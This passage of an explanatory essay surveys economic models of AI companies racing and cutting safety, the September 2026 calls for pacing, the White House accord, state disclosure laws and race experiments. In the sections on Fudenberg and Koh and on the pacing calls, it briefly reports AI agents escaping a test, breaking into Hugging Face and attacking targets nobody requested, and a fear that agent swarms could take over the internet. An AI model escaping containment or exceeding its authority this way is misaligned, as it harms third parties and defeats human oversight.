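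Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how competition could force companies to cut safety. The models can't prove that AI companies behave this way, but they show what would have to be true for companies with good intentions to cut safety anyway.

### Two teams and one prize

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The chance of an AI disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

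A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 are competing, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time without a disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and avoids disaster in 90% of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The rival's expected payoff drops to about 0.4, which gives it a reason to cut safety too.

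Teams stop cutting safety when a slightly better chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk. Suppose both teams are at safety level s and one lowers its own level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/μ.
- It was already going to win half the time, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/2.

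The two are equal when s = μ/(2e), which is 0.5 in this example. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what both would get with complete safety. But if only one team went back to complete safety, it would win just one time in eight and its payoff would fall to 0.125.

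### More rivals, more hostility and more information

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
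| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, adding more teams makes each one less likely to win. Each team then has less to lose by making a win riskier, while a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before. Less hostile teams take fewer risks because they mind losing less.

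A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, so the closest races are the most dangerous. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 1. If it chooses a safety level of 0.2, its rival can catch up only by abandoning all precautions, and a win with no precautions is worth nothing. If the leader chose a higher level, the rival could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. So the leader stays at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

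In the less hostile races in the table, however, making every capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can also reduce the danger, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Doubling μ to 2 in the original two-team example removes the danger, because a team then gains too little from cutting safety.

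The result depends on the assumptions that only the first team to finish wins anything and that every gain in safety reduces a team's lead. The AI industry hasn't fit the first assumption very well so far, since Anthropic started years after OpenAI and still became hugely valuable. People who expect a far more powerful AI to give its owner a decisive advantage would reply that nobody has gained that advantage yet.

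The second assumption fits some kinds of safety work better than others. Competition for customers already gives companies a reason to prevent many ordinary accidents, but Trout thinks they neglect research into possible catastrophes, which does little for them in the short run. The model is therefore more accurate for a company deciding whether to spend three months looking for rare, disastrous behaviour than for one deciding whether to fix a chatbot that annoys its customers.

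In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case in which no developer knows its own capability or its rivals', because no one knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now sell their models, so rivals can test them on the day of release. That moves the industry towards the right-hand columns of the table, where the danger is greater.

### Racing towards an expected loss

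Companies may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when they would rather nobody built it, according to a model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

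In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows why a company may join a race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose the company values being first with safe AGI at 100 and would lose 300 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. With few rivals, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so being first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. With more rivals, everyone hurries and the chance rises to 30%. Being first is then worth −20, so the company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is certain to go ahead, staying out is worth −90, because the company gets no prize and still faces the 30% risk of catastrophe. Joining with an even chance of being first is worth −55,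 which is better than staying out.

Dziuda gave the same explanation to her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), saying that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while building it, and also ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Such requests are weak evidence for the model, though, because a company might also want regulation to look responsible or to burden smaller rivals.

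More money for each firm always brings AGI closer, but it reduces the danger only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it increases the danger. Restricting companies' computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with only a few firms.

The firms accept a losing race because staying out doesn't protect them. That assumption is realistic for a catastrophe that threatens everyone, but less so for one that mainly ruins the company responsible, as when Cruise lost its permit and Waymo kept expanding. The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is also only partly realistic. A company can't use the same chips for training and safety tests at the same time, but a new rival usually brings its own investors instead of drawing on an existing budget.

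Polborn, one of the three researchers, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper, every developer has a product to compete with, and the least restrained developer determines the risk for all of them. A single developer is fairly careful. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, developers are most reckless when there are two of them and become less reckless as more join, because a developer that slightly relaxes its restraint is then less likely to change who wins.

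In Polborn's model, how decisive a technical lead is matters more than the number of rivals. If a slightly stronger product is almost certain to win, all the developers drop their restraint, however little they value winning compared with survival. It is therefore safer to conclude that having any rival is dangerous than that each additional rival increases the danger.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which the size of the possible catastrophe does not affect whether the players slow down. The players are two states, each deciding when to deploy AGI, though Tan thinks the same reasoning applies to other races with a shared risk.

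Deploying AGI costs I. With probability p it is safe, and the first player to deploy gains its full value, V. Otherwise both players lose D. In a winner-takes-all race, the expected payoffs are:

- for the first player: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the second player: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/p, however large D is.

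Suppose deployment costs $10bn, AGI is worth $100bn and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $500bn. The player who goes first expects to lose $30bn and the other $100bn, so both want to go first. If a catastrophe would cost each player $5 trillion instead, the first expects to lose $930bn and the other $1 trillion, so going first is still better by $70bn.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values at which players deploy despite expecting a loss. In this example, the region runs from $12.5bn to $137.5bn when a catastrophe costs each player $500bn. Raising that cost to $5 trillion extends the upper end to about $1.26 trillion without making any player more careful.

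In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe does not deter a player from deploying, because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy with the same risk. But in a nuclear standoff, a side that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the size of the catastrophe does deter it. In the AGI example, if one player's waiting led the other to wait too, both would expect to lose nothing rather than $30bn.

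Tan's defence is that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to keep going. That is a strong assumption for companies, because they can see whether a rival has held back a release, and a government can stop all the companies under its authority at once. A company that comes second also usually keeps some customers. If the second player in the example got 40% of the value, going first would pay only if that value were above $62.5bn, rather than $12.5bn, and if it got half, going first would never pay.

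A cost that falls only on the first player doesn't cancel out either. If an unsafe deployment also cost that player $100bn of its own money, going first would pay only if it were worth more than $37.5bn. But this deterrent works only if the player has $100bn to lose, so limited liability weakens one of the few things that could slow such a race.

Tan also considered a case that fits AI companies uncomfortably well, in which a player believes its own methods are safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks AGI has an 80% chance of being safe in its own hands but only 70% in the rival's. Coming second then means an expected loss of $150bn, so going first is $120bn better instead of $70bn. The extra $50bn is D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities, so it grows with the size of the catastrophe. A leader who thinks "better us than someone worse" therefore has more reason to hurry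 the more they fear a disaster. If they have overrated their own methods, hurrying brings no extra safety.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the length of a race in months. It models three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

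The model includes a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety research gradually reduces the hazard. Two forces make the companies go faster than they would if they chose a speed together:

- The contest is their rivalry for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives before the others.
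- The hazard externality is the danger that a company's speed creates for its rivals. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies, but each counts only its own loss.

To compare the two forces, Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard over the whole period for a company to accept the delay. With N companies, the required reduction is Nr + k(N − 1)q. Here r is the monthly discount rate (a measure of impatience), k measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize, and q is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

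Gan sets r at 0.0025, k at 0.075 and q at 0.5. Three racing companies then need a reduction of about 0.083. If they chose together, 0.0025 would be enough, because a month's lead would gain them nothing and they would take the whole danger into account. The contest accounts for 0.075 of the difference and the hazard externality for 0.005.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
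|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with a lead counting twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| The same, with a lead counting half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

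These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would use half their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to produce that split. The 18 months is therefore an input, and the model's result is the 69 months that would follow if the same companies obeyed a common rule.

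Competition can force companies to cut safety even when it is far from winner-takes-all. A company with a year's lead over two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

The results also depend on how dangerous the technology is. If the race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Removing only the contest for the prize closes 69% of that gap, compared with 91% when the risk is 75%. Those shares overstate the contest's role, because the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other, and whichever Gan removes first seems to matter more. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap at the higher risk and 44% at the lower one. If the danger is moderate, then, the contest explains less of the gap and the hazard externality explains more.

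The model fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12% or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes the companies settle on spending half their computing power on capability. A longer takeoff causes less trouble. If the takeoff would last 36 months with the companies racing, a shared rule extends it to 84 months.

Gan's most important assumption is that safety knowledge grows with time, even when capability barely improves. Without that learning, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not make them. If OpenAI is right that it learns from each system how to make the next one safe, companies may learn less about stronger models from years spent with weaker ones than Gan assumes.

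A takeoff with 0.06% of computing power spent on capability is also close to a halt. It ends after 69 months only because computing power in the model doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold by then. Investors might not keep paying for that growth while the product barely improved. The common rule also maximises the companies' own value, without counting losses and benefits to everyone else, so 69 months isn't necessarily the best pace for society.

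In Gan's model, the companies would slow to the same pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous. The two results are compatible because a team in Armstrong's model learns only how close its rival is, while a company in Gan's gets everything its rivals have discovered. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

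### What one careful company can achieve

Gan also tested what happens if one of the three companies slows down alone. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. A milder cut to 10% lowers the chance to 68%, compared with 52% if all three companies made the same cut.

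Rivals do not always slow down in response. For small changes near the starting point, they speed up if the prize is less than three times each company's value without it. Other models have more hopeful results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a convincing commitment to caution can slow competitors. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

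Gan's formulas also give a rough idea of how much the careful company would lose by holding back. At 0.06%, it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. Its expected value would fall by about a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe. If all three companies promised to slow down, each could still gain by breaking the promise. The voluntary White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed.

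The companies in Gan's model care only about their own value. A founder who also cares about everyone else, and whom shareholders can't dismiss, might give up a fifth of the company to cut the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. That founder would still face a 57% risk, nearly all of it from the two companies that kept racing.

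## The case that competitors can hold back

People who think competitors can hold back argue that a company rarely has to slow down alone. They accept that a company that did so would fall behind and remove only part of the danger. But rivals can watch each other and adjust their pace, and customers, staff and governments can make rushing less profitable.

### Two companies that can see each other

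Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company can set its speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Greater capability raises a company's own profit and lowers its rival's. Safety improves at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed.

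There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the safety level. If it goes above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk stays the same or grows as the gap between capability and safety widens.

An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the hazard changes the outcome. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a company's own profit by about 22% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, the companies discount future profits at 15% a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety level.

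- If the hazard is below 5% a year, the companies race. Racing adds about five percentage points a year to their profit growth even when both do it, which outweighs the danger, so neither would keep a promise to hold back.
- If it is between 5% and 10%, either racing or pacing can last. Both companies would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- If it is above 10%, pacing can last but constant racing cannot. Even against a rival that never slows down, a company with a small lead does better by staying at the safety level until the rival catches up.

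The middle case is the most interesting. At a hazard of 7%, a company that starts level with its rival at the safety level can expect the following, in multiples of its current annual profit:

| | Rival keeps pace with safety | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps pace with safety | 10 | 4.5 |
| Company races | 14.3 | 8.3 |

If the companies had to choose once and for all, both would race, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. They would each end up with 8.3 instead of the 10 they would get if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. But if a rival can see the company speed up and immediately does the same, racing brings the company 8.3 rather than 14.3, so it does better by keeping to the slower pace.

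Secrecy weakens this restraint. If a company's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At a 7% hazard, pacing can continue despite a delay of up to about 4.7 years, but at 5.5% the limit is only about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Their model assumes that a hidden system harms nobody before its release. This assumption is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

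Companies can also wait too long to hold back. In the 7% example, two evenly matched companies that are already more than ten months of full-speed work ahead of safety would need to pause for over 20 months, and they would earn more by continuing to race. The model also assumes that everyone knows where the safety level is. Real companies can't measure it, and two of them could disagree in good faith about whether either had gone too far.

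### Why danger restrains these companies

In the "suicide region" that Tan describes, a bigger catastrophe does not slow the players down. The two models differ because Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh allow it to respond. As the table shows, when the rival races, the company faces the 7% hazard whether it races or not, so the danger gives it no reason to hold back. When the rival keeps pace with safety, the company faces danger only if it races.

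Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can last if the harm from failure outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that players in that model decide before the race begins, whereas players in his are already racing. But the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can stop in the middle of a race, provided their technology is not too far ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's account seems to better fit companies that release a slightly stronger model every few months and can study each other's products. Tan's fits a final, irreversible step that gives the winner lasting power over everyone else.

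The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also lose only their own profits in a disaster. The risk of a disaster that killed millions would restrain them no more than an equal risk of one that only closed both companies. They would hold back more readily if they counted some of the harm to others.

### Talk of a race

If companies' expectations of each other can determine whether they race, then talk of a race might help to start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield treated safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would make sacrifices if it trusted the others to do the same, and looked for ways to build that trust.

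Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this argument mainly about countries. People who want the United States to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes sense only if the opponent is certain to race. They find that certainty implausible, and add that a country's conduct affects what its opponent does.

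Whether competitors hold back can depend on how dangerous racing is, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side then does better by racing, whichever choice the other makes. But if the risk of catastrophe lowers both sides' scores by 2 whenever anyone races, racing alone brings only 2, so a side that expects restraint will hold back and score 3. A side that expects the other to race will still race, because it scores 0 by racing and −2 by holding back.

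People use talk of a race to oppose regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI argued against some copyright restrictions by saying they would hurt America in its race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Trump administration as an example of critics of regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors. It is harder to show that such talk made anyone move faster, because AI companies were already competing for customers and investors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies race if the hazard is low enough, regardless of how they talk about it.

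### What customers and recruits reward

Companies might also take more care because it is good for business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build on it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lead to fines or lost reputation for the agencies. The supplier does not bear these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

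The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wins some business from the others by being safer. Suppose there are five agencies offering similar services, and doubling the safety data halves accidents. Tsoy's formulas imply that they would collect nearly twice as much data as would maximise the industry's profit. But competition doesn't always increase safety spending, because it also reduces the profits that make the spending worthwhile.

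The supplier may spend too little on safety because its work helps every agency, but its fees recover only part of the benefit. Suppose it recovers half, and must collect four times as much data to make its contribution twice as useful. If the agencies are also doing some of their own safety work, the supplier will collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more data, but each negotiates its own fee.

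Frontier AI companies are the suppliers here. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it supports relying on the market only for accidents that a company's customers will notice. It gives little reason to expect a supplier to spend money on preventing its AI from helping a stranger attack a hospital.

Anthropic argues more broadly that competition can spread careful practices, which it calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means showing that a careful practice is workable, so that other companies copy it to attract staff and customers. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become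 much more interested in the practice.

Amodei's strategy could plausibly work for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little compared with the recruits they attract. Publishing a safety method might qualify, but delaying a profitable model for six months probably would not. Amodei is also describing his own company's success. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

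In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi read an earlier essay by Amodei as a commitment to racing, because it argued that others would go ahead regardless. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, was harsher. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because it seemed more cautious, which is how a race to the top should work. He resigned that September, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). A company can therefore win recruits by being more careful than its rival and still be less careful than those recruits think necessary.

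### The calls for pacing in September 2026

A few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

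Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
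2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). He had already proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared an interview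 in which he had suggested that rivals review each other's models.

Musk later qualified his position, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect people from some misuse. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model it would also make restraint harder, because rivals would have to wait longer to discover how far a company had got. Evaluators could shorten that wait only if they were allowed to tell outsiders about a company's progress as well as its safety.

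A company can endorse a slowdown online without giving anything up, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that cynics took Amodei's essay for marketing. Letting in evaluators is a more serious commitment because they may find something embarrassing.

One objection to pacing is that it would protect the companies already in front. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warned against letting companies use safety to lobby for rules that give them a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This is a good objection to expensive paperwork. If every developer had to spend $20m a year on audits, the largest companies would hardly notice, but a start-up might close. The objection is weaker against a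 limit on how fast the most capable models improve, because that would give smaller companies time to catch up.

Rivals that agree to hold back better products look much like a cartel, and The Business Times reported that it was unclear whether competition enforcers would allow such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

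The other main objection is that pacing would help China. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and making models harder to steal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But China's *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can wait because the follower also slows down once it has caught up. If China would not slow down at that point, American companies could pace themselves only until it caught up. The chip restrictions might make the American lead last longer, but they also give China a reason to refuse to cooperate.

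### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an outside auditor would check them again, and an independent committee of the board would make sure the company fixed any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government auditor or specify a common way of testing models.

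The accord also sets no limit on speed, so a company could meet all four commitments while improving its models as fast as it can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

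At a later meeting with officials, on 3 December, the companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. These dates at least let outsiders see whether the companies keep their promises. But each company will choose its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

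### What liability, audits and state laws change

The hypothetical $100m company shows why rules that sound equally strict can have very different effects. It gains $30m by releasing its product before a rival, but the release has a 5% chance of causing an accident that does $2bn of damage to outsiders.

| Rule | What changes for the company | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | It gains $30m and expects to lose $6.5m from an accident | Releases |
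| A $1m fine | It gains $29m instead of $30m | Releases |
| A published audit | Nothing, unless customers, investors or insurers react to the risk | Probably releases |
| Compulsory insurance for all $2bn | It pays a premium of about $100m, if the insurer knows the risk | Waits |
| A test that both rivals must finish before release | Waiting costs perhaps $5m instead of $30m | Waits |

Tan calculates that liability would remove the suicide region if it reached twice the loss each player would suffer in a catastrophe. If each player would lose $500bn, liability would have to reach $1 trillion. Few companies could pay this, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no court left to collect it. Tan accepts the second point, but argues that liability would still deter developers because they cannot know in advance whether people would survive a failure.

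Baker Botts reports that a federal task force is considering how to use existing liability laws against AI companies. The task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1m, which is less than a day's revenue for any company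 the law covers.

Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Disclosure can still affect a company's decisions indirectly. An insurer that reads an honest audit can charge a risky company more. A court deciding whether a company took proper care can compare the company's conduct with its published framework. Prompt incident reports also give rivals some idea of what a company is building, which makes restraint a little easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a company may respond by promising less in its framework.

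Unlike a test that bound every competitor, these disclosure duties don't reduce what a company loses by waiting. In November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would go further by requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and by setting speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely.

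## Does competition reduce care? Experiments and field data

Economic models predict that competitors will either cut safety or hold back, depending on the models' assumptions. Experiments and field data can show what people do when they have a rival. There is little evidence of this kind from AI companies, so most of it comes from studies of paid volunteers, scientists and older industries.

### A race for a £2 prize

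In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid a little more. Players could see each other's earlier choices and progress. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

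Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played unsafely half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. In the main analysis of 338 participants, players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time.

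The researchers later added the group with a 10% maximum risk, which played unsafely 64% of the time. The difference between this group and the one with a 60% maximum is hard to interpret because 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other traits, the researchers found no clear effect of the maximum risk.

Raising the maximum risk may have made so little difference partly because a narrow lead was worth so many points. In a nine-round race, two players who always played safely would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe move, that player would win outright and could expect about 103 points with a 60% maximum risk, or 99 with a 90% maximum.

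After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices. The clearest was that players seemed to copy unsafe moves. If a player had just played safely but the rival had not, the player's odds of switching to unsafe play almost doubled, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The pattern appeared after rounds in which both players had chosen safety. It was statistically significant in one version of the analysis, just below the usual 0.05 cutoff (p = 0.048), but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that did not separate rounds this way, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafely.

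Researchers who search their data after a failed prediction will often find a pattern. If they test 20 independent links that don't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual test for statistical significance. An exploratory result is therefore a good reason to predict the pattern in advance and run a new experiment, but it can't confirm the pattern by itself.

The copying result is probably too strong to be a chance finding from searching the data. But some pairs may have played less safely than others throughout, which would make the two players' choices match even if neither was reacting to the other. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the link shrank by more than half and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

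They also simulated players who imitate successful strategies. With a 10% maximum risk, always playing unsafely did best, while with a 90% maximum, the best strategy was to start safely and then copy the rival. But the simulation matched the volunteers' behavior best when strategies spread almost at random.

The experiment can't test the race claim directly, because every player had one rival and competed for the same prize. It doesn't show how often the same people would have played unsafely with no rival or with a smaller prize.

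The game also put the danger on the player who took the risk, whereas in the AI races that worry critics, much of the harm would fall on outsiders. If a setback had cost a stranger money instead, unsafe play would have been more profitable in every round, and only conscience would have held players back. It is unclear whether this would have led to more unsafe play or less, because some people might gamble with their own £2 but not with a stranger's.

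Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models, in groups of two to five players. Adding rivals had no consistent effect across models. Models that could recall the rules often lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings. Changing the required answer format could also change a model's later choices, although the rules stayed the same.

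This is weak evidence about companies. The models' choices changed with the wording, so they don't reflect a stable value placed on safety, and a language model in a game has no investors or customers to lose. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and apply them only to the models and prompts they tested.

### Scientists who fear being second

Scientists who race to publish provide a better test, because in some fields outsiders can measure the quality of their work. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) studied 20,434 entries in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each entry has objective scores for the quality of the data and how well the proposed shape fits the data.

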